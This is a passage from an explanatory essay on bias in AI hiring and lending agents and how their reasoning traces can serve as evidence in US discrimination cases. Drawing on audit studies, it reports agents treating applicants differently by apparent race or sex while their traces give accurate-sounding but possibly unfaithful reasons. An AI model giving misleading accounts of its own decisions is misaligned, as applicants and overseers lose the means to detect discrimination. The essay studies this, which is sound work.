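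Morla and colleagues first had to correct their own mistake. In an early draft, they found that the spread between the highest and lowest of six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of an identical profile, and they took this as substantial bias. But six random numbers normally spread further apart than two do. With bell-shaped noise and no bias, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six scores and 1.13 for two, a ratio of 2.25. Chance therefore explains nearly all of the apparent bias. Anyone who compares several groups in an audit can make the same error.

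The corrected study covers 7,909 decisions by three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and the small downloadable Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the 34 combinations of model, task and condition showed a significant difference between the groups, all in hiring. White men's names scored lowest in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. These gaps are small, at 16% to 31% of the typical variation in score when the same request is repeated.

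The difference could still affect who gets an interview. In one of the four combinations, Sonnet advanced 50% of the candidates with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. But when Haiku reasoned step by step, Black men's names scored lowest, by 4.5 points. This was the widest gap in the study, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Asking for reasoning or debate did not consistently increase or reduce the differences.

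Morla and colleagues saved only the decisions and scores. These were enough to detect the differences, but they cannot show whether any model mentioned race.

### Which groups do the models favour?

In these experiments the models mostly favoured women and minority applicants, whereas studies of human employers have usually found bias against racial minorities. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

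The age of the model explains part of the difference. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models matched profiles for about 6,000 real job advertisements. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. Each of the thirteen later models either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most of the later models they tested for a sex gap favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

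Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations, although they tested only one model from the older generation. They switched reasoning off and asked for one-word answers, so they had no reasoning traces to examine.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examines whether the cause lies in post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and match human preferences. The study tested 29 models on 177 occupations and stated each candidate's traits explicitly. After post-training, models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, but chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Before post-training, the same models showed much smaller differences, but they also barely responded to qualifications,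 so they were not yet making meaningful hiring decisions that could be fair or unfair.

Other audits have found disparities in the same direction. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes moderate race and gender disparities in assessments of real applications for teaching jobs. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, the eleven models in this research rated women and minority candidates slightly above white men.

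*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on CVs written for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names, but the researchers added languages, hobbies, volunteering and school activities that suggest an ethnicity and a sex, such as playing in a kompang drum ensemble for a Malay candidate. The models tended to favour CVs with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. They could identify the candidates' ethnicity almost perfectly, mainly from the languages listed.

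One possible explanation is that post-training has taught models to be careful with obviously Black or female names, but not with less obvious cues such as a drum ensemble. Singapore also has different ethnic groups and stereotypes, so comparing the two sets of results does not isolate the effect of the cue. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short explanation before the decision did not reliably reduce disparities and may have increased them for some models. They also cite two 2024 studies in which language models preferred profiles associated with white candidates.

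The direction of the bias can even change with the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them recommended paying her less. Because the study included GPT-3.5, its results make it harder to divide models into an older generation that favours men and a newer one that favours women.

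Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between a man and a woman. They picked the woman 56.4% of the time for a benefit, such as a promotion or a mortgage. They picked the man for a layoff or an eviction 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. An employer that found its agent favoured women in hiring could not assume that it also favoured them in dismissals. When the choice brought a benefit, the models also picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time, so the order of the candidates mattered about as much as their sex.

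Some of the newest models may have smaller biases, or biases that are harder to detect. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score CVs against seven fixed criteria, and found no significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the scores or rankings. But running unchanged CVs again replaced about 30% of Luna's top-five shortlists and 18% of Sol's, and that much noise could hide a small bias.

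Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing any text. It gave nearly the same scores every time, which let them detect differences of a fraction of a point out of 100. If an employer switched to this kind of software, the tool would be easier to audit, but a claimant would have no reasoning to read.

Title VII protects white men as well as Black women, and the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that workers from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. If Claude 4 Sonnet rejected a man but would have interviewed a woman with the same CV, he would have as much difficulty proving intent as a woman would in the reverse case, because the trace would not mention his sex.

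A model that favours women on average can also still disadvantage some of them. Wang and colleagues found that models penalised female candidates more than male ones when a profile listed no work experience. Missing experience is not the same as a career gap, but the result suggests that such a model could treat a man's incomplete CV more generously than a woman's. The woman rejected for her career gap would need a test on CVs like her own.

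### Stereotypes that may not change the outcome

The opposite error is also possible, because a model might write down a stereotype that has no effect on its decision. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, examined traces from two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, using the same family of test stories as Turpin. In one story, a Muslim and a Mormon run from the scene shortly before a bomb explodes, and the question is who probably planted it. One of the models first wrote that the story did not contain enough information, which was the right answer, but then wrote about extremist groups and chose the Muslim.

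Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each step of the models' reasoning for bias from 0 to 4. They looked most closely at questions about age, where the models did worst on the ambiguous stories. Stereotyped steps were more common in traces that led to wrong answers, but traces that led to right answers could also contain one or two. In some cases the model produced a stereotype, then rejected it and went back to the facts.

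The researchers then removed the stereotyped steps and gave the remaining reasoning to other models, which answered more accurately than when given the full version. This suggests that the stereotypes could mislead a model that read them. It does not prove that the stereotypes caused the original mistakes, because the deleted steps may also have contained most of the argument for the wrong answer.

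A model can write that something is not relevant and still be influenced by it. If the screening agent had followed its remark about starting a family with "but this is not relevant", the employer would cite that as proof of fairness, but it would not be conclusive.

An expert would want to know how often the agent writes such remarks both when the applicant's sex changes the decision and when it does not. Arcuschin and colleagues measured the first rate for many traits but not the second, because they checked the reasoning only in pairs of applications where the decisions differed. Wu and colleagues found stereotypes in reasoning traces that ended in the right answer, but did not test whether changing the person's group would have changed that answer. An employer that can read the traces could calculate both rates by rerunning its own applications with the names changed.

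## How much weight should a trace carry if it mentions, or omits, a protected trait?

Suppose the company's screening agent rejected 1,000 women last year, and an expert has rerun each application many times under a woman's name and under a man's. In 100 cases the agent rejects the CV more often under the woman's name, so the applicant's sex counted against her. In the other 900 the name makes no difference. The expert then searches the original reasoning traces for remarks about family. (All the numbers in the career-gap example are invented.)

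| | Trace mentions family | Trace does not mention family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex counted against her | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Sex made no difference | 27 | 873 | 900 |

The woman with the career gap applies this year, and her trace contains a remark about family. Before anyone read the trace, the probability that her sex had counted against her was 10%. Among last year's applicants, 57 had a similar remark in their traces, and sex counted against 30 of them, so the remark raises the probability to about 53%. Without the remark, the probability would have fallen to about 7%, because sex counted against 70 of the 943 applicants whose traces didn't mention family.

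The same calculation works for any agent:

odds after a mention = odds before × (share of affected decisions with a mention ÷ share of unaffected decisions with a mention)

Here the odds that sex affected a decision start at 1 to 9. The agent mentions family in 30% of the affected decisions and 3% of the unaffected ones, so a mention multiplies the odds by ten. Silence multiplies them by 70/97, or about 0.72. A mention is therefore fairly strong evidence that sex mattered, while silence is weak evidence that it didn't, because most of the women whom the agent treated worse also have no mention of family in their traces.

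The result depends heavily on how often the agent mentions a trait that didn't affect its decision. If it mentioned family in 10% of the unaffected decisions instead of 3%, the remark would raise the chance only to 25%. Some models comment on traits very often, as Grok did with race. If an agent mentioned family in 70% of affected decisions and 65% of unaffected ones, a remark would raise the chance from 10% to about 11%. If a model almost never mentions the trait, its silence is almost no evidence either way.

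An expert would have to measure both rates on the employer's own agent, since the published experiments mostly supply only the first.

### Direct evidence or a stray remark?

Courts use the three-step *McDonnell Douglas* framework when there is no direct evidence of intent, as the Fifth Circuit explained in *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026), so a claimant with direct evidence can skip it. When a claimant's best evidence is a remark, the two sides therefore have reason to dispute whether it is direct evidence or a stray remark.

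The phrase "stray remarks" comes from Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was a senior manager at an accounting firm that refused to make her a partner. Partners had written comments on her candidacy, and one advised her to take a course at charm school. O'Connor distinguished such comments from remarks by people who had no part in the decision, and from remarks by decision-makers that were unrelated to the decision process. The comments about Hopkins were not stray, because the partners wrote them while evaluating her.

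Some courts have since turned the distinction into a four-part test. In the Fifth Circuit, a remark can count as direct evidence if it concerns the protected trait, is close in time to the decision, comes from someone with authority over the decision, and relates to it. A reasoning trace does well on this test almost automatically, at least if the court accepts the agent as the decision-maker. While evaluating this applicant, the agent wrote the remark about her starting a family, and it then rejected her.

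But the checklist is only a way of guessing whether a remark was connected to the outcome. The guess is reasonable for a manager, who would seldom write about an applicant's children while assessing her unless he thought they mattered. In the invented figures, 27 of the 57 remarks would do just as well on the checklist as the rest, even though sex made no difference in those cases. A judge who applied the checklist to traces without asking for the two rates would be assuming that the remarks were connected to the outcome.

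A trace's weight also depends on its wording. "Reject: likely to take maternity leave" would be direct evidence if the court attributed the agent's reasons to the employer, because Title VII defines sex discrimination to include discrimination based on pregnancy. Many courts would call "May mean she is starting a family" circumstantial evidence, because a jury would have to infer that the agent counted that possibility against her and would not have counted the same gap in a man's CV against him.

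That label would not defeat her case. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a manager had told Roger Reeves, aged 57, that he was so old he must have come over on the Mayflower. The appeals court discounted the remark because the manager had not made it in the direct context of the dismissal, and the Supreme Court held that this was an error. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), the Court held that a Title VII claimant can use circumstantial evidence alone to prove that a protected trait was a motivating factor.

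The lead opinion in Hopkins's case also explained what a motivating factor is. Sex was a motivating factor if, when the employer was asked for its reasons at the moment of decision, a truthful answer would have included that the applicant was a woman. A trace closely resembles that answer, but nobody can assume it is truthful.

### When the trace mentions nothing

If the trace discusses only recent experience, it probably satisfies the second step of *McDonnell Douglas*, where the employer has to produce some evidence of a legitimate reason. A record from the moment of decision is better evidence than a reason that a manager reconstructs a year later. The trace is much weaker as proof that the agent treated her fairly, because on the invented figures it lowers the chance of discrimination by only three percentage points.

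The employer may argue instead that it relied on the agent in good faith. Several appeals courts protect an employer that honestly believed its reason, even if the reason was mistaken. The Sixth Circuit also requires a reasonably informed decision based on particular facts, which is harder to show if nobody had ever tested the agent. Creel and Rynarzewska point out that if the jury disbelieves the good-faith argument, the claimant needs no evidence of motive beyond her prima facie case under *Reeves*. They also warn that if someone inside the company had raised a concern about the tool and nobody acted on it, the document recording it will come out in the lawsuit.

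A claimant usually attacks a stated reason as a pretext by trying to show that it is false. That is difficult here because this claimant does lack recent experience. The problem is likely to be common with language models, whose stated reasons are often accurate facts picked from the application. The janitor in the loan experiment did report an unusually high income, and only the model's treatment of that income changed with his race.

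Judges disagree about whether a case should end if the employer's stated reason is factually true. In *Ismael v. Roundtree* (2025), Judge Tjoflat wrote for the Eleventh Circuit that it should not. Ahmed Ismael, a deputy sheriff born in Iraq, had complained that an officer kept calling him a terrorist. Eight days later, the sheriff's office dismissed him for driving his patrol car to a job interview. Ismael had made the trip, but former colleagues swore that personal detours were common and went unpunished. The investigator handling his complaint had also emailed another sheriff's office that Ismael's disciplinary record was all right "thus far".

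The trial judge ruled for the sheriff because Ismael had not shown pretext. Tjoflat reversed, writing that an employer's reason can be true, and can even have helped cause the dismissal, while an unlawful reason was also a but-for cause. A claimant can therefore reach a jury with what the Eleventh Circuit calls a "convincing mosaic" of circumstantial evidence, which may include suspicious timing and ambiguous statements. "May mean she is starting a family" is an ambiguous statement, and a rerun showing that the agent treats men differently would be much stronger evidence.

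Brandon Holloway had no such evidence in his Fifth Circuit case against Procter & Gamble. The company had documented his breaches of its purchasing rules, and he had misused a company credit card. He said the company had treated colleagues of a different race more leniently, but testified that everything he had was "based off of how I feel". He had not used discovery to look for more. The court ruled for the company.

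A changing explanation is another familiar sign of pretext, but it is harder to interpret when it comes from an agent. The same CV might produce "lack of recent experience" on one run and "limited spreadsheet skills" on the next only because of randomness in the model's wording. It is more suspicious if the employer's managers later give the court a different explanation from the one in the trace, because people made that change.

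### Is *McDonnell Douglas* still the law?

Courts still use the *McDonnell Douglas* framework as of December 2026, although a growing number of judges want to abandon it. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the framework but assumed, without deciding, that it belongs at summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can end a case before trial. Justice Thomas wrote separately, joined by Justice Gorsuch. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), he objected that the framework draws artificial lines between direct and circumstantial evidence and does not account for employers with mixed motives. Courts also use the framework for age, disability, housing and contract claims, so the dispute extends well beyond Title VII.

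The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to reconsider *McDonnell Douglas*. Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* describes refusals in March 2025 and January 2026, and Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026) reports another in May. In October the Court turned away a fired career counsellor who had raised the same question, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

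Lower courts are therefore settling the question themselves. The Fifth Circuit panel in Holloway's case held that its own precedents bound it to the framework, but two of the three judges said they would welcome a chance to revisit those precedents. In a July 2026 dissent, a Tenth Circuit judge accused that court of ignoring the Supreme Court's instruction to be flexible about pretext. If the critics win, a judge would ask only whether a jury could find that sex was a motivating factor. That would help a claimant in a case where the agent gave a true reason for its decision but treated men differently.

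### Running the case again

The applicant's expert now reruns her own CV, 200 times under her name and 200 times under a man's. The agent rejects it in 62% of the runs with her name and 48% of the runs with the man's. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the expert divides it by its standard error, using the overall rejection rate of 55%:

z = (0.62 − 0.48) ÷ √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 2.8

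If the name had no effect, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so the name almost certainly matters. The size of the effect is less certain, since the data are consistent with a true gap of about 4 to 24 percentage points.

The trace still affects how convincing this result is. Results like these are at most about 50 times as likely if the name matters as if it doesn't. They could raise the chance that sex counted against her from 53% to about 98%. If the trace hadn't mentioned her sex and she had started from 7%, they could raise it only to about 80%, and she would want a bigger test.

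The expert has to keep the whole original prompt when rerunning the model. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, asked language models for advice about people with different names, repeating each question 100 times per name. Adding a relevant number, such as the person's previous salary, removed most of the gaps between names, but adding description sometimes widened them. A rerun with a shortened prompt could therefore find a bias the real system did not have, or miss one it did.

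Salinas and colleagues also question whether this kind of test measures disparate treatment, because it shows the effect of a name, which may suggest class or age as well as race or sex. They treat their own results as possible evidence of disparate impact instead, but acknowledge that some legal scholars disagree. The objection is weaker here because the remark about starting a family suggests how the agent interpreted the name and the gap. A cautious expert would also use several names of each kind and add a version of the CV that states the applicant's sex.

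A rerun cannot reveal a state of mind either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved that behaviour alone does not determine whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair. They assumed that the system acts on an internal model of the world, and showed that different internal models can produce identical behaviour. This limit matters only if the court wants to know what the agent believed, since behaviour is the right thing to measure for causation.

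### Did her sex cause this rejection?

The rerun shows that the agent treats her CV worse under a woman's name, but she might still have been denied an interview under a man's name, because the agent rejects the CV in almost half of those runs.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out how much an experiment can reveal about a single case. They define the probability of necessity, PN, as the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. If p₁ is the rejection rate with the woman's name and p₀ the rate with the man's, then

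max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

With 0.62 and 0.48, the lower limit is 0.14 ÷ 0.62, or about 23%. The upper limit is 0.52 ÷ 0.62, or about 84%.

The range is so wide because the two rejection rates don't determine how much the rejections overlap. If the agent's randomness is like a roll of a fair 100-sided die, her CV fails on 62 sides under her own name and on 48 under a man's. If all 48 are among her 62, the name made the difference on only 14 of the sides that rejected her. But the two sets could share as few as 10 sides, since 62 and 48 add up to 110, and then the name made the difference on 52. More runs would not settle the matter, because they would only measure the same two rates more precisely.

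PN is exactly 23% if we also assume that a woman's name never helps an applicant on any roll, because every roll that rejects the man then also rejects the woman. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is reasonable for a poison, which rarely cures anyone, but less reasonable for a language model, because a different name can change the whole course of the trace.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible for a disease only if the exposure more than doubled the risk. When the risk more than doubles, PN is above 50%, provided nothing else distorts the comparison. Here the risk is only 1.29 times as high. The agent rejects the man in 48% of runs, so it would have to reject her in more than 96% to meet the courts' standard.

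The trace may help to narrow the range. If the employer runs a downloaded model, the expert can restart it many times from the point just before the remark about family, with the remark in some runs and without it in others. Suppose the agent rejects her in 90% of the runs with the remark and 40% of those without it. The probability that the remark caused her rejection is then at least 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, which is more likely than not. This measures the effect of the remark rather than of her sex, but the remark is the link she is trying to prove between her sex and the rejection.

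### Which statutes require which kind of cause?

| Claim | Causation test | Who has to prove what would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII discrimination | Motivating factor | The employer, if it wants to limit the remedies |
| Title VII retaliation | But-for cause | The claimant |
| Age discrimination by private employers | But-for cause | The claimant |
| Race discrimination in contracts (section 1981) | But-for cause | The claimant |
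| Disability discrimination in employment | But-for cause, in most appeals courts that have decided | Usually the claimant |
| Equal Protection Clause | Motivating factor | The public body, if it wants to escape liability |
| Credit and housing discrimination | Not settled by the Supreme Court | Depends on the court |

Under Title VII, the rerun could be enough for the woman with the career gap to show that sex was a motivating factor, provided the court attributes the agent's treatment of her to the employer. To avoid paying damages, the employer then has to prove that it would have rejected her anyway (the same-decision defence). The range from 23% to 84% implies that the chance of this is between 16% and 77%, so on these figures alone the employer can't show that it is more likely than not.

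The employer could try to show that a woman's name never helps an applicant with this agent. There would then be a 77% chance that the agent would have rejected this applicant anyway, and the defence would succeed. But the employer would be telling a jury that its agent's bias runs only against women.

If the agent had speculated about an older applicant's retirement plans and the rerun had produced the same range of figures, the applicant would probably lose, because he would bear the burden of proving but-for causation. An applicant can therefore win a sex discrimination case but lose an age discrimination case with the same evidence about the same software. A Black applicant can use Title VII and section 1981 together, but the rerun would help her more under Title VII.

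Judges may be reluctant to treat a rejection as one draw from a range of possible outcomes. They could instead compensate people for the chance they lost. Judge Posner suggested this in *Doll v. Brown* (1996) for promotion cases, where the best-qualified candidate might still not have got the job. The woman with the career gap had a 38% chance of an interview and would have had a 52% chance under a man's name, so she lost 14 percentage points. Courts have not generally adopted this approach in discrimination cases.

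### Traces that mention race in order to be fair

A model may also write about race because it is trying not to discriminate. Suppose an agent notes that an applicant's name suggests she is Black, and adds that this should not affect her score. The note proves only that the agent noticed her apparent race, and *Feeney* held that awareness of a group is different from acting because of it. A rerun would show whether the score stayed the same.

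The case is different if the agent adds two points to her score to offset possible bias. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests on the basis of race or sex. It is unsettled whether an agent's assessment of a CV is such a test, but the employer faces a second problem even if it isn't.

New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black and Hispanic ones, and the city feared a disparate impact lawsuit. Firefighters who had done well, nearly all of them white, sued and won in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Supreme Court held that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A sentence about disparate impact concerns in one applicant's trace would fall far short of that standard.

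The Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that finds a bias in trial runs and fixes the agent before using it has a much stronger legal position than one whose agent corrects scores applicant by applicant.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling bears most directly on traces like Grok's remark that a university applicant's background "adds diversity value". The Court reasoned that because places are limited, favoring some applicants because of their race disadvantages others. But it allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if they tie it to something like her courage or leadership. A trace could be the best evidence of whether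 an agent considered the applicant's race itself or what she had done in response to her experience of it. Under the ruling, an agent could favor an applicant because she "led a campaign against segregation at her school", but not because she was a "likely underrepresented minority based on name".

That case concerned universities, and older Supreme Court decisions still let employers adopt some voluntary affirmative action plans. But *Ames* leaves little room for informal preferences. In that decision, the Court repeated its earlier statement that Title VII forbids "[d]iscriminatory preference for any group, minority or majority". The law may change again soon, because the Court has agreed to consider what role disparate impact evidence should play in a school admissions dispute, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*.

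A trace like Grok's is usually useful to someone other than the person it describes. The remark about diversity helped that applicant, so the claimant would be a rival who lost the place, and the evidence would be in the favored applicant's file.

Disability is an exception to much of this, because employers often have a duty to take it into account. An agent that disregards a two-year employment gap because the applicant was having cancer treatment has mentioned and used a protected trait, but the employer may have been obliged to disregard the gap.

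### Using the trace to find out what the agent noticed

A trace can be useful even if it doesn't give the agent's real reasons. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) illustrate this in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* with an invented lender that uses an agent to service loans. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders, and proposes freezing some accounts or sending them to collection. A person reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves roughly a minute and a half for each.

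The lender does not record its customers' sex. But while drafting reminders, the agent infers from names that some customers are probably women, and writes this down. Darapaneni and colleagues generated a log of 6,000 such accounts by computer and built in a bias against customers whom the agent took for women. They then checked whether an audit could find it:

1. Take from each trace whether the agent thought the customer was a woman or a man.
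2. Sort the accounts into ten bands according to the risk score that the agent saw.
3. Within each band, compare how often the agent proposed collection or a freeze for the two groups, and average the differences.
4. Check the result with a regression that holds risk constant.
5. Compare the agent's guesses with the customers' actual sex.

The agent proposed harsh action for 36.9% of the customers it took to be women and 31.2% of those it took to be men. The gap was 6.0 percentage points among customers with similar risk scores, so differences in those scores don't explain it. The regression estimated the strength of the bias at 0.36, close to the 0.35 that Darapaneni and colleagues had planted.

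This shows that the method works on data made to suit it, but doesn't show how real lending agents behave. The method still has two advantages over rerunning the agent. It needs only the log, so it would work even after the provider had withdrawn the model. It also doesn't rely on the agent to report its reasons, because it uses the trace to establish what the agent noticed and takes the evidence of bias from the outcomes.

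The last step of the audit covers the 902 customers whose sex the agent misjudged. The agent proposed harsh action against 314 of them. Darapaneni and colleagues consider it sex discrimination when the lender freezes a man's account because the agent took him for a woman. An audit that used only customers' actual sex would overlook him. But not all 314 were victims of the bias, because many would have faced the same action for their risk scores, and some were women whom the agent took for men, which would have helped them.

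The audit can find a bias only if the agent writes its guess down, and the experiments with names suggest that many models rarely do. It also can't show whether the agent acted on the guess itself or on something correlated with it, such as a customer's occupation. Rerunning some of the accounts with the names changed would help separate these two explanations. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, the audit depends on a log that the agent's designers chose to keep.

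## Can a claimant obtain the reasoning and put it before a court?

The woman with the career gap knows that the employer turned her down, but she may not know that an agent read her CV, and she has not seen the line about starting a family in its reasoning. Before a jury can read that line, she has to start a case without it, find out which company holds it, get it before anyone deletes it, and persuade a judge to admit it.

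Starting a case is fairly easy. A claimant must first file a charge with the EEOC, normally within 180 or 300 days of the rejection, depending on the state. The agency can demand the employer's records while it investigates. If she then sues, her complaint must plausibly allege discrimination, but under *Swierkiewicz v. Sorema* (2002) it doesn't have to set out a full prima facie case. But a claimant who wants a judge to act quickly needs evidence at the outset, and workers rarely have any about software.

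### The Meta layoffs

Twenty-six current and former employees sued Meta on 13 July 2026, while the company was cutting about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. All had taken or requested protected leave or asked for a disability accommodation. According to Hinckley Allen's *Meta's AI Layoff Lawsuit* (2026), one scientist received her layoff notice two days before her baby was due.

The workers alleged that Meta had used several internal AI systems to select people for dismissal, including a language model assistant called Metamate and a productivity score based on keystrokes, screen content, emails and browser history. A worker's score would fall while she was on leave because she would not be typing.

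The workers asked the court to stop the dismissals and, as Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports, to order Meta to preserve its data. Meta replied with a declaration from a human resources director, who said "human business leaders" had made the decisions using documented, neutral criteria. Judge William Orrick refused the emergency order on 17 July. He found that the workers could not show Meta had used AI in the dismissals, because "they were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, a Reuters analysis, explains that he felt bound to accept Meta's account because the workers had no evidence to rebut it.

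The evidence the workers did have came from people. According to Fortune (2026), one worker said a manager had warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs. An employee can't find out about a score this way.

Orrick found "serious questions going to the merits" and ordered Meta to explain how it had selected four workers whose visas depended on their jobs, but he did not decide whether the company had used AI. Miller (2026) reported in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that, by the hearing on 24 August, Orrick was still not persuaded that the workers were likely to win.

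Discovery would come next in an ordinary lawsuit, but the Meta workers had signed agreements to settle disputes by arbitration, a private process in which a paid arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Orrick wrote that testing the credibility of Meta's witnesses would require discovery in the arbitration. Even if that discovery produces damaging evidence, other workers may never learn of it. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers, told Wiessner that someone who proves a system discriminates "left and right" has no way to share that information with colleagues. In *'Wave of the Future'*, Black (2026) reports that Brian Markovitz, another employment lawyer, expects such disputes to end in confidential decisions with little value as precedent.

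Arbitration can also make the reasoning trace harder to obtain if a model provider holds it. In *CVS Health v. Vividus* (2017), the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not let arbitrators order outsiders to hand over documents before a hearing. Job applicants are often better placed than employees because they usually haven't signed an arbitration agreement. Workday, for example, has no such agreements with people who apply for jobs with its customers. The woman with the career gap can probably go to court too, unless the employer put an arbitration clause in its application form.

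### What she can ask for

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers what is at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The material doesn't have to be admissible at trial.

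The trace of her own application should pass easily, since it is one short file about the decision she is challenging. She should also ask for the instructions the employer gave the agent, which may reveal a human motive. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithms as Exhibit A* warns employers about a related record, the questions managers type into chatbots. If a manager asked how to dismiss a pregnant employee without getting sued, the employee could offer the question as evidence of pretext.

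The claimant will meet more resistance if she requests other applicants' traces. She needs them to compare how often the agent mentions family when sex affects its decision and when it doesn't. The employer can object to the cost and to the loss of the other applicants' privacy. A judge could reduce the cost by ordering only a sample, and protect privacy by having names removed or limiting access to the lawyers and experts. However, her expert may need the names in order to vary them when rerunning the agent.

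The employer may also argue that the trace is irrelevant because a person made the decision. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) identifies this argument in several disputes. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant challenged a refusal by officers who used Chinook, a program that displays applications in condensed form and offers ready-made reasons for refusing them. The applicant did not get the spreadsheets, the officers' working notes or a risk indicator. The government had deleted the spreadsheets daily, and the court considered the notes and the indicator irrelevant because it regarded Chinook as an organisational tool.

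An American employer whose recruiter clicks "reject" on the agent's advice could argue the same thing. The applicant has a good reply in the cat's paw doctrine, under which an earlier step can cause a rejection even if a human makes the final choice. But a judge may require some evidence that the recruiter relied on the agent before letting her see what it wrote.

Cen and colleagues call this a Catch-22 because a claimant can't justify her request without information that she can get only through that request. They examined 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Most of those disputes were over a developer's central trade secret, so a note about one job applicant should be easier to get.

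They also argue that one form of access can often replace another. An employer that wants to keep its scoring instructions secret could let the applicant's expert test the agent under supervision. That would be enough for a counterfactual test, but a new run won't reproduce what the agent wrote when it rejected her.

### The Workday discovery order

On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles discovery disputes in *Mobley v. Workday*, ruled on the applicants' requests for Workday's bias tests, its customers' applicant data and its own workforce filings. The applicants obtained only the workforce filings.

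The applicants had asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias testing of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with the job requirements. Workday said attorney-client privilege protected all of it. The privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The applicants argued that data scientists had written the code and that regulations, not lawyers, had determined what to test.

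Beeler sided with Workday, relying on its statements that its lawyers had curated the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that no regulator had received the results. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an account by a firm that defends employers, says she drew on *Suboh v. Bellsouth* (2004). The court there held that raw data behind a statistical analysis isn't privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be, because they reveal the lawyer's thinking.

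The applicants replied that Workday had given up any privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive privilege. Houston Harbaugh adds that Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased, and warns that a company that uses favourable test results as a defence may have to disclose the data behind them.

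The request for customers' applicant data depended on Rule 34, which requires a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". Beeler treated control as a legal right to obtain the documents on demand. Workday's contracts give its customers ownership of their data and let Workday disclose it under a court order, but she did not consider this permission a right to demand the data. Some customers had responded to the applicants' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to resolve this themselves.

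In June, Judge Lin left the privilege ruling in place, calling it "well-reasoned", but she wanted a second look at whether Workday possessed the data, since it was on the company's servers. Strydom reports that in July the court found Workday did not possess it, because the data is in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts forbid it to open freely.

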